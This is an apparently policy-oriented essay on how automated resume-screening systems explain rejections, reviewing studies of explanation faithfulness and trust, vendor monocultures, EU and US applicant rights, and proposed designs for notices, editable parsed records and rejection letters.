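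Twenty models explained decisions made under seven sets of rules. In six of the sets, when two or more reasons applied, changing the facts behind just one of them almost never changed the outcome. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason, the person could not have succeeded by changing the facts cited. The strongest models did much better, although several still failed on more than a fifth of cases with four or more independent reasons. Asking the models to list every rule helped.

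Knockout questions work the same way. An applicant who can't work weekends and has no driving licence may get a letter that mentions only the licence, pay for lessons, and then be rejected over weekends. Checking the letter for accuracy would not catch the problem. When Arunkumar V had language models judge whether the reasons were correct, they approved nearly all the explanations. A strong model did spot the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

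### Whether people notice a false explanation

In many experiments, people rate a decision as fairer when they are given reasons for it, but any reassuring text might do the same. In a pilot reported in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021), 58 people read explanations of loan refusals in varying detail. From the shortest version to the fullest, the rating for procedural fairness rose from 3.28 to 3.91 out of 5, and the rating for trustworthiness rose from 2.92 to 3.83. The same model made every decision and was right about 80% of the time, so people trusted it more even though it was no more accurate. All of the explanations were true, so we can't tell from this pilot whether false ones would have worked as well.

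An applicant's trust in a screener is warranted when it rests on evidence that would have been different if the screener were worse. An outsider's test with published errors is evidence of this kind, provided that the outsider would have published a bad result too. But a thoughtful letter to the applicant doesn't warrant trust if the employer's software would have written an equally thoughtful letter about a mistaken decision.

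Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closer to testing whether explanations produce warranted trust. They showed 125 people, in five groups of 25, an AI's answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned more for correctly judging whether an answer was right. The table covers four of the groups and is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

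| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing. Their results are a little more favorable than that, since an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could be chance. But only arguments on both sides made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, and most rejection letters give only one side. The paper also cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one kind of explanation at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

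People respond to what an explanation contains. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants thought a discriminatory explanation accounted for the decision about as well as an ordinary one, but they judged it more unfair. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019), a study of more than 160 online workers, found that some styles of explanation were better at exposing a model that was unfair throughout, and others at exposing unfairness in particular cases. Both results depend on the unfair factor appearing in the explanation, and no such factor appeared in Todd Baker's rejection.

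### Who can check

Critics of perceived-fairness studies can fairly object that false explanations may raise the ratings. Applicants can't reasonably be expected to detect such explanations. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), people used an "E-meter" that supposedly read their mood from what they wrote, but it responded at random to words of more than four letters. Many trusted it far too much, even though they knew their own moods better than any software could and a short experiment would have exposed the trick. The researchers called for outside audits of algorithms that make important decisions.

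Ana can check the facts about herself, but not how much the certificate counted or whether her name affected the decision. To find that out, someone would have to run the software several times on each of a set of altered resumes, and only the employer, the vendor or somebody they give access to can do that. Applicants' ratings are still useful for learning how a letter makes people feel, but they can't show whether it is true.

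Even a tester with full access finds only the effects of factors she thinks to vary. Swapping names on resumes, for example, would reveal the gap that Karvonen and Marks found, but not the effect of a resume's position in a pair.

### Rejected everywhere by one vendor

An explanation of one decision also leaves out what happened to the applicant elsewhere. Many employers buy their screening from the same few vendors, so one company's software may judge the same person repeatedly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is based on the records of one vendor, pymetrics, from 2018 to 2022, covering about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications, and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics screened applicants using online games, not resumes. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought, and the company's 555 models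 compared applicants' play with that of people already doing the job. On average the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and a recruiter was unlikely to look at those.

Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, received no recommendation for any of them. If each refusal were independent and had a 41.8% chance, the figure would be 0.418<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.02%. The pattern is clearer among the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, a much larger group. About 10% of them received no recommendation, compared with about 3% if the refusals were independent.

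This is partly because the company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days and some employers shared the same model, so applying again was not always a fresh chance. But some people may also have been unsuitable for every job they applied for, and good independent judges would have rejected them too. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the work. They compared their results with a field experiment on 108 American companies, in which rejections by different employers were close to independent. But that experiment used made-up applicants whom its designers had tried to make equally appealing, so employers had less to agree about.

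The researchers also had the vendor score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But someone applying within a realistic range of jobs would need about 25 applications to bring the chance of being refused everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the refusals were independent.

Overall recommendation rates can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which meets the usual American guideline that a group's rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. When the researchers examined positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data fell short of the guideline for Black applicants, and about 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of these positions.

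An applicant who receives ten rejections will naturally take them as ten separate judgments of her. If the same vendor screened her for all ten jobs, the rejections may depend a good deal on assessment games she played in a single afternoon. She could not learn this from ten accurate explanation letters that each covered one job.

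## What the law entitles applicants to be told

Only someone with access to an employer's software and records can check whether its stated reasons for a decision are true, and few employers offer that access. Laws in the EU and several American states give applicants some rights to information, but these rights differ so much that an applicant's chance of finding an error depends largely on where she applies.

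Some rules entitle an applicant to notice, reasons, a copy of her record, or human review in her own case. Audit rules provide the public with statistics about groups. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued these statistics much less than rights they could use themselves. The table shows what the main regimes offer an applicant as of early December 2026.

| Regime | Notice | Reasons | Her own record | Human review | Published audit |
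|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes | If software alone decided | Yes | If software alone decided | No |
| EU AI Act | From 2 December 2027 | Since 2 August 2026, on paper | No | No | No |
| New York City | Yes | No | No | She may ask, but the employer may refuse | Yes |
| Illinois | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| California privacy law | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | From 1 January 2027, with wide exceptions | No |
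| Colorado's 2024 act (enforcement stayed in April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Notice, and software that is not AI

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that screens with an "automated employment decision tool" must tell applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in advance, and must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. The list tells applicants a little about the process, but in the interview experiments such information often failed to improve applicants' opinion of the employer. Illinois has required notice since January 2026, under an amendment to its Human Rights Act. The notice clause refers to "an employee", but the covered uses of AI include recruitment and hiring.

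EU employers will have a similar duty from 2 December 2027. A provision of the AI Act, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires employers to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or helps make decisions about them. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in part by Mishcon de Reya, the notice should also mention the right to an explanation.

Ana's employer might not owe her any of these notices. New York's rules cover tools in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights, but her employer set the 8 points a year by hand. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its output, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Illinois uses a similar definition.

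The parser that misread Ana's resume may well be AI, but the preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow task that need not count as high-risk. A regulator could argue that the parser and the points rule form a single system, and that a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Even so, laws written for AI fit her case badly, and data protection law fits it better because it covers automated processing of any kind.

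### Reasons under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU handle personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's highest court reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so applicants are protected without having to object.

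Employers can still automate rejections if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up its shortlist. An employer with three hundred applications would find it harder to argue that automation is necessary.

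An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter approve the software's choices. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations bind national courts, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores for would-be borrowers. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have said that the lender made the decision, and the lender could not have explained the score.

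By analogy, a hiring vendor may be making automated decisions if recruiters nearly always follow its scores. That would weaken the claim, which British employers also made to the ICO, that screening tools only support a human decision. But an applicant can't see how often recruiters overrule the software, so she would struggle to prove that they drew strongly on her score.

When software does decide, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in a 2025 case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which could not explain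 the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that were given the same value. To let her check this information, the expert thought, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU set a different standard. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough, and the company cannot plead that the system is too complex. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.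 A letter with this kind of counterfactual explanation would have told Ben to get his certificate and his fourth skill.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made. An employer that explained its decision to Todd Baker by citing his government career would not meet this standard if his name had been the deciding factor. An employer that uses a language model to reject applicants may be unable to meet it at all, because it often can't find out which factors produced a particular answer.

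Vendors may also object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court held that this doesn't justify refusing all information. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. So an official may be able to check an explanation that the applicant can't, but only after the applicant has complained.

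### What the postponement does to Article 86

The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that filter applications or evaluate applicants. The decision must affect her significantly, in a way that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right still applies when a recruiter makes the decision based on the system's output.

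The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant it. AlgoSoc argues that this may limit the right's practical effect, because the GDPR already covers many of the same cases. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the right interpreted generously, and its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

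*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main duties for employers using recruitment software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include human oversight and the duty to notify applicants.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that any provision the amendment did not postpone, and that was not already in force, began to apply on 2 August 2026. On this reading, applicants in the EU already have the right to an explanation, but employers don't yet have to tell them that a high-risk system is involved.

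Employers have two good arguments against this reading. The provision that classifies recruitment software as high-risk is itself postponed, so an employer can say that no such software is legally high-risk yet. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this would exempt software bought in 2025 from Article 86 even in 2028, if the vendor had not significantly redesigned it.

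An applicant could reply that legislators listed exactly what they wanted to postpone and did not include Article 86. Until a court settles the question, she has a stronger claim under the GDPR. After that, much may depend on whether replacing one language model with another counts as a significant change in design.

### Seeing and correcting the record

For Ana, a right to see her record is more useful than a right to reasons. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to the personal data that an organisation holds about them, whether or not software made the decision. Article 16 lets them have mistakes corrected. In CK's case, the CJEU distinguished the right to an explanation, which covers how the company reached its result, from the right to the data, which lets the person check that the data is accurate.

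If Ana asked only for an explanation, her employer could lawfully send the counterfactual about her years of experience, which wouldn't alert her to the missing certificate. A copy of the record would show both errors.

In the United States, California comes closest to this. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets applicants ask larger businesses for the personal information held about them, including inferences, and have errors corrected. New regulations by the state's privacy agency apply from 1 January 2027 to software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in hiring. Employers will have to notify applicants before using it and, on request, explain its logic and the outcome for the applicant who asked. Separate rules under the state's employment discrimination law, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for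 four years but do not entitle applicants to see it.

Colorado's 2024 act went further. It required employers that rejected someone with the help of a high-risk AI system to state the principal reasons, how the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The applicant could then correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. If the act covered the employer's software, Ana would have received the information she needed without having to know what to ask for.

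She might not be able to enforce those rights. The AI company xAI challenged the act in federal court, partly on free speech grounds, and the US Department of Justice joined the suit. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general asked the court to pause the case because the legislature might replace the act before it took effect on 30 June. On 27 April 2026 the judge stayed enforcement until he could rule on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to what a legislature can offer applicants than to what they can demand in Colorado today.

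*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes two newer measures that concern people who already have jobs and would give rejected applicants no information. A Connecticut rule, effective from 1 October 2026, requires employers that announce large layoffs to disclose in writing whether AI contributed to them. A California bill, SB 947, would stop employers from using AI alone to fire or discipline workers.

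### A person who can change the decision

An applicant who finds an error still needs someone to correct the decision. Where the GDPR allows an employer to reject people automatically on the basis of a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result, but she isn't guaranteed an interview.

New York City's notice must tell applicants how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but the city's rules don't require the employer to provide an alternative process. Other laws may entitle an applicant with a disability to an accommodation, but someone like Ana can ask for a recruiter and be refused.

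California's new rules let applicants opt out, with exceptions. An employer can deny the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. It can also deny it if it uses the software only to assess how well people would do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Most resume screening software exists to make that assessment, so many employers will probably rely on this exception. Their applicants could then have neither an opt-out nor an appeal, but would still have the right to an explanation.

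### What New York publishes, and who checks

Local Law 144 also requires employers to have a tool independently audited for bias within the year before they use it, and to publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. If 50% of men and 40% of women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

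In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, which is under 5% for each. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules don't cover an employer whose recruiters give the score no more weight than other criteria, and each employer judges for itself whether that is the case. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without these documents is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

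The New York State Comptroller reached a harsher conclusion in a December 2025 audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two about these tools in two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

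The small number of complaints is not surprising, because an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that the employer should have sent her one. Fines start at $500 for a first violation.

Europe has stronger rights, but enforcing them can take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed CK's right to an explanation, and the decision became final. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her nothing more, and the Viennese authority responsible for enforcement accepted this. The CJEU ruled only in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian decision, and sent the case back to the Viennese court. One case can't show how often employers ignore such requests, though few applicants in Rigotti and colleagues' survey recalled receiving any information.

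### Two theories in American courts

American applicants have no general right to an explanation, so some have tried to apply older laws to screening software. In January 2026, two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar California law. According to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, they allege that Eightfold secretly scored applicants' likelihood of success from 0 to 5 and compiled dossiers on them. They argue that these are consumer reports, the legal category that includes credit reports and many background checks.

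The 1970 law covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports on them to others. Information about a person's character or personal characteristics counts as a report when an employer uses it to decide whether to hire her. Some allegations in the complaint fit this wording. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert", and Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) describes an allegation that the company gathered data from social media profiles.

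If the plaintiffs are right, the employer must tell the applicant that it will obtain a report and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must send her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute errors, and the reporting company must investigate, usually within 30 days. This is better than the GDPR in one respect, because she receives the report before the rejection and without asking for it.

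TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that courts should not stretch a decades-old law to cover AI developers and should leave the matter to legislators. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in October 2024 that treated some algorithmic hiring scores as consumer reports, but withdrew it in May 2025.

The outcome may depend on what the vendor adds. A company that collects outside information and sells an assessment looks much like a background-check agency, but the comparison is weaker for a company that only supplies software for an employer to run on the resumes it receives. Ana's case is of the second kind, so a win for Kistler might not help her.

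The plaintiffs filed in a California state court, and by April 2026 the case had a federal docket number. AI CERTs reported that written arguments on whether to dismiss the suit were scheduled to continue into June. No ruling on the theory has emerged, and in October Mills still described the case as a test of it.

In the discrimination suit Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, claims that Workday's screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). He sued the vendor rather than the employers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

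She has since ruled on further attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026, according to Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026), she let disparate impact claims proceed, which allege that a practice harms one group more than others, whatever its purpose. In her latest ruling, on 22 June, she granted parts of Workday's motion. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she kept the claims under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state. A hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is due in March 2027. There has not yet been a trial on whether the software discriminated.

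The two suits would expose different errors. A consumer report would show Ana her missing certificate, if the law covered her employer's software, but Todd Baker's report might be completely accurate and still not show the effect of his name. Plaintiffs in a discrimination suit could uncover that effect, because they can obtain evidence from the vendor and compare thousands of applicants. Such a suit would not help Ana, because her resume's two-column layout has no connection with her sex, race or age.

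### Ana in Vienna and in New York

Suppose Ana applied for the payroll job in Vienna. The GDPR covers the employer's points rule even though it isn't AI, and the employer's privacy notice should have told her that software rejects applicants automatically. After the rejection she asks for a copy of her data, and the employer normally has a month to reply. The copy shows two years of payroll experience, no certificate and a score of 46. Anyone who knows her career could quickly see that the experience and certificate entries are wrong.

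She can then have the record corrected and demand that a person reconsider the decision. Her true score is 90, so she should go through. But after she has waited a month for the data, the employer may have hired someone else, and the GDPR doesn't oblige it to keep the job open. She also had to know that she could ask for the data, and to think it worth asking after a polite rejection email.

In New York City, Local Law 144 probably wouldn't cover the points rule Ana's employer uses, so it would entitle her to nothing. If the employer instead used a vendor's trained model with the same faulty parser, the law would apply. Ana would be notified at least ten business days before the tool was used and told that it assesses payroll experience, skills and certificates. She could read the impact ratios for women on the employer's website. She could also ask for a recruiter to assess her instead,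 but the employer could refuse.

After the rejection, Ana could write to ask what type of data the employer had collected for the tool, where it came from and how long the employer would keep it. The employer could truthfully reply that it had collected resumes from applicants and would delete them after a year. That reply would give her no reason to suspect that the software had misread her resume.

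## Designing explanations for resume screening

In Vienna, Ana could correct her record only after she had been rejected and had waited up to a month. If the employer had shown her the record before scoring it, she could have corrected it in a minute and stayed in consideration. The table lists that step and four others that would lead employers to judge her on what her resume contains. Showing applicants the parsed record would help Ana most, but it has the least supporting evidence.

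| Step | Best evidence for it | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| A notice with a short reason for using the software | A video giving reasons made AI screening seem fairer to German employees | That a few written lines would do the same |
| The parsed record, open to correction | Tests show that parsers make many errors | That applicants would notice the errors and fix them |
| A score built from what the job requires | Rewording a resume can reverse a language model's decision | That applicants would trust a fixed rule more |
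| Reasons that give the recorded facts and the shortfall | People thought loan refusals fairer when the letter named the deciding factor | That applicants rejected on their resumes would react in the same way |
| A correction or appeal that reaches a person able to reverse the decision | Wang and colleagues' job seekers chose systems with an appeal 15.6 points more often | That the reviewer would get the cases right |

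### The notice

The payroll employer could put this in its advertisement:

> We use software to score applications for this post because we receive several hundred and want to judge them all by the same rule. It counts payroll experience, four payroll skills and a payroll certificate. You can check what it has recorded before it scores you. If we turn you down, you can ask a payroll manager to review your application.

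The notice gives the reason first because students in the interview experiments thought a procedure fairer when they read reasons for it than when they read a description of it. The notice still lists the criteria, since counting payroll experience for a payroll job is unlikely to unsettle anyone, although no experiment has tested that. It also admits that the employer wants to save time, which is honest but may lose some goodwill. It omits the points for each item because they would mostly help people who are tempted to claim skills they don't have.

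### Showing Ana the parsed record

Some recruiting software already lets applicants correct what the parser extracts from their resumes. Oracle's *Integration With Resume Extractors* describes how this works in PeopleSoft, a line of HR software. When an applicant uploads a resume, the parser immediately fills in the application form, which she can then review and correct. If an entry the parser created lacks a required detail, a red icon appears and she can't continue until she supplies it.

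This might have been just enough for Ana. If the parser had created an entry for her earlier job without its dates, and the employer had required dates, she would have had to type them in. Her five years' experience and three skills would then have earned exactly 70 points. But the screen would not have flagged the missing certificate, because the parser had no entry for it. An employer that scores by fixed criteria could easily deal with this by asking about each criterion it failed to find: "We found no payroll certificate in your resume. Do you have one?"

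Other products give applicants less to check. The parser in Workday does not fill in skills or languages, according to *Concept*, a 2023 page from the company's administrator guide. Employers can also hide parsing from outside applicants, so that people can apply faster for jobs that don't need a resume. Zoho's *Parsing Review* displays the parsed values with an accuracy figure, but covers only resumes that arrive through the employer's inbox or that a recruiter pastes in. The recruiter therefore does the checking, though an applicant like Ana has more reason to look.

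Corrections can also help later applicants. *Job Aid for applying using the Resume Parser*, a school district's instructions, explains that when the parser doesn't recognise a degree, the applicant picks the right one from a list. An administrator then links the unfamiliar name to the standard one, and the software recognises it next time. An employer could do the same with job titles, so that "wages clerk" counted as payroll experience from then on.

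None of these organisations reports how many errors applicants catch, and no published trial seems to have measured it. The nearest evidence is *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025), which tested a career-advice chatbot on 20 active job seekers. Each uploaded a resume and a job description, received a match score with reasons, and could question the chatbot about it. One participant said that if the system overlooked a skill on their resume, they would naturally point it out and ask how it changed their odds. Most of the others also said they would make allowances for mistakes. Participants' median trust rating was 30% higher for the chatbot than for their past experiences of hiring. However, they were comparing a new tool with memories, and the chatbot couldn't reject them.

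Checking the record might work less well on an actual application form. Many people already dislike retyping their resumes, and someone on her fifth application may click through without reading. The employer should therefore show only the few fields that affect the score, on a page that works with a screen reader, and should not treat a click on "confirm" as proof that the record is right. An employer could run a simple trial by showing the record to a random half of applicants, then having staff compare both groups' final records with the original resumes and count the errors that changed a decision.

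### Scoring what the job requires

An explanation can be no better than the criteria behind it. *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (2026) notes that job descriptions often differ from what the job requires. Employers assemble them from templates, reuse old ones, or leave the writing to people who won't make the hiring decision. An employer that takes its criteria from such a description could reject Ben for lacking a skill that nobody in the payroll department uses, and its explanation to him would still be accurate. The criteria should come from someone who can defend them, such as a payroll manager who knows why a certificate is worth 20 points.

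A fixed rule also protects applicants from the effects of wording. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* recommends that audits test whether a system gives the same decision on equivalent versions of a resume, as well as whether it ranks stronger applicants higher. A rule that adds up recorded facts passes this test as long as the parser finds the same facts in each version. A language model could still read the resume for the rule to score. It could recognise a wages clerk's job as payroll work, for example, and quote the line it relied on, so that Ana could see any error it made.

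A points rule, however, ignores everything the employer didn't think to list, and a model that reads the whole resume might be fairer to an applicant with an unusual career. But the model's judgments can be less certain than a ranked list makes them look. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) compared ordinary rankings, based on one score per applicant, with a method that reflects uncertainty by giving each applicant a set of possible ranks. The two generally agreed poorly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the overlap was 0.71 for a pharmaceutical warehouse post, 0.23 for a payroll post and 0.002 for a sales executive. Which applicants reach the top of such a list can be arbitrary, so an employer shouldn't tell the person in eleventh place that the tenth was better.

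### The letter, and who reads the reply

Suppose Ana is in a hurry when she checks her record. She adds the certificate but doesn't notice the missing dates, which the form leaves optional. The letter could read:

> You scored 66 and needed 70. We recorded two years of payroll experience (16 points of 40), three of the four skills (30 of 40) and a payroll certificate (20 of 20). The two years come from the line "Payroll officer, 2024 to present". If we have missed anything, you can reply within ten days. A payroll manager will read your original resume and can put you through to an interview.

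The quoted line shows Ana that the employer counted only one of her jobs. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) reports a similar need among 30 job seekers, recruiters and company representatives who tried a system that matches people with vacancies. When an explanation included information that wasn't in the CV, participants wondered where it had come from, and several wanted a direct link to the source. They also rated the system almost the same whether its explanations were real or random. The participants were reading other people's CVs, so Ana should find it easier to spot a false reason, but only if the letter is specific enough to check.

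Some job seekers think fair treatment includes a rejection letter that gives reasons. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with a Danish recruitment agency. When they asked nine job seekers what fairness in hiring meant, three mentioned getting feedback from the company, and one of those three wanted "a decent reject" that explained the decision.

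The reply has to reach someone who understands the job as well as someone with the authority to change the result. In Bhattacharya and Verbert's preliminary interviews, a senior staff engineer described being rejected three times for a manager's post. The engineer eventually wrote to the hiring manager on LinkedIn and learned that an HR recruiter had seen no experience of managing people. The engineer had that experience, but the recruiter didn't know what a staff engineer does. An appeal to the same recruiter would probably have failed. The employer also needs to keep an interview place open until the ten days are up, so that Ana can still be interviewed if she wins her appeal.

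### Applicants, recruiters and auditors

Ana's letter would be of little use to a recruiter comparing 300 applications. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, showed the same recommendations as text, bar charts and network graphs to two job seekers, two recruiters and two company representatives. The job seekers wanted a short text with the essentials at the top, and found the chart almost useless until they imagined one about their own skills. Both recruiters also preferred text. One wanted a lot of it to discuss with applicants and companies, but neither would rely on it without reading the CV. The company representatives preferred a simplified graph. Six participants are too few to establish what each group wants, but it is worth designing the tool so that recruiters can check the original CV, because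 it contains anything the parser lost.

Recruiters may also like an explanation without understanding it. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked three applicants and was modelled on an existing product. The managers then saw a second version with one of three additions: the main factors behind each applicant's place, counterfactuals such as the salary at which someone would drop a place, or a list of the system's general criteria. All three additions raised the managers' opinion of the dashboard. To test understanding, Kalff and Simbeck asked them to judge five factual statements about what it displayed. The general criteria lowered the number of correct answers by about half an answer in each group of managers, whether their knowledge of AI was low, medium or high. Counterfactuals lowered it among those who knew least.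 The main factors helped only those who rated their own knowledge highly, and that group had started from an oddly low score.

Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so tiredness may have contributed to the falls. Even so, a list of general criteria seems a poor way to help a recruiter, because she still has to work out how they apply to each applicant. Ana's breakdown does that for her.

Explanations can also change whom people choose. In *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management*, 194 participants, mostly students, chose between pairs of equally rated applicants for three jobs. Three pairs for each job included one applicant who was a foreigner, an older person or a woman, depending on the job. Some participants saw that an AI recommended this applicant, some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some saw both and some saw neither. The table shows how many of these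 applicants they picked, out of three.

| What participants had | Foreign applicants (IT) | Older applicants (project management) | Women (accounting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| Explanation only | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.47 |
| Recommendation only | 1.98 | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Both | 2.43 | 2.24 | 1.98 |

The recommendation alone reliably helped older applicants and women. Adding the explanation reliably changed the recommendation's effect only for foreign applicants. Each group appeared in a different job, so the mixed results may be due more to the jobs than to the groups. The explanation also promoted the AI more than it gave evidence, stressing that the AI used objective criteria and encouraged diverse choices. A text that makes recruiters follow good recommendations would presumably make them follow bad ones too, and Wilson and colleagues' participants copied a biased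 AI without any encouragement. It would be more useful to show recruiters the lines of the resume behind each score and warn them when two applicants are too close to separate.

Recruiters also need to know about applicants who don't appear on their screen. One recruiter told Kaya and Bogers, "maybe around CV number 20, I would get distracted", and a member of the agency's HR staff described taking the first 30 qualified people and never reaching equally qualified ones on the next page. Another recruiter suggested comparing the list with the pool it came from. If women make up half of the qualified applicants but 18 of the 20 people on the list, something has gone wrong.

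An auditor would make that comparison across all applicants and separately for each job, since Bommasani and colleagues found disparities in single positions that did not show in the overall rates. Auditors also need permission to run the software on altered resumes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that queries the scorer twice for each decision to estimate how much the score fell because of details linked to protected characteristics. The tool can give an auditor a ranked list of suspect decisions, or send a suspect rejection to a person before it becomes final. It could have caught Todd Baker's rejection but would have missed Ana's.

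Vendors have to explain their systems as well. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for developers preparing for the EU's AI Act, including how they verify that their explanations reflect the process that produced the output, and how they check that recruiters interpret the output correctly. Kalff and Simbeck's results suggest that surveying recruiters on whether they find the dashboard helpful would not show whether they interpret the output correctly.

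### Tailored and inflated resumes

Employers have good reason to worry that applicants will learn from precise explanations which skills to claim. Past the Bots' *2 in 3 Job Seekers Claim They've Been Rejected by AI* (2026) cites a Huntr survey in which 42% of respondents said they would use AI to exaggerate or misrepresent part of a resume if it helped them get an interview. Past the Bots sells resume checks, and people who say they would exaggerate may not do it, but the temptation is common.

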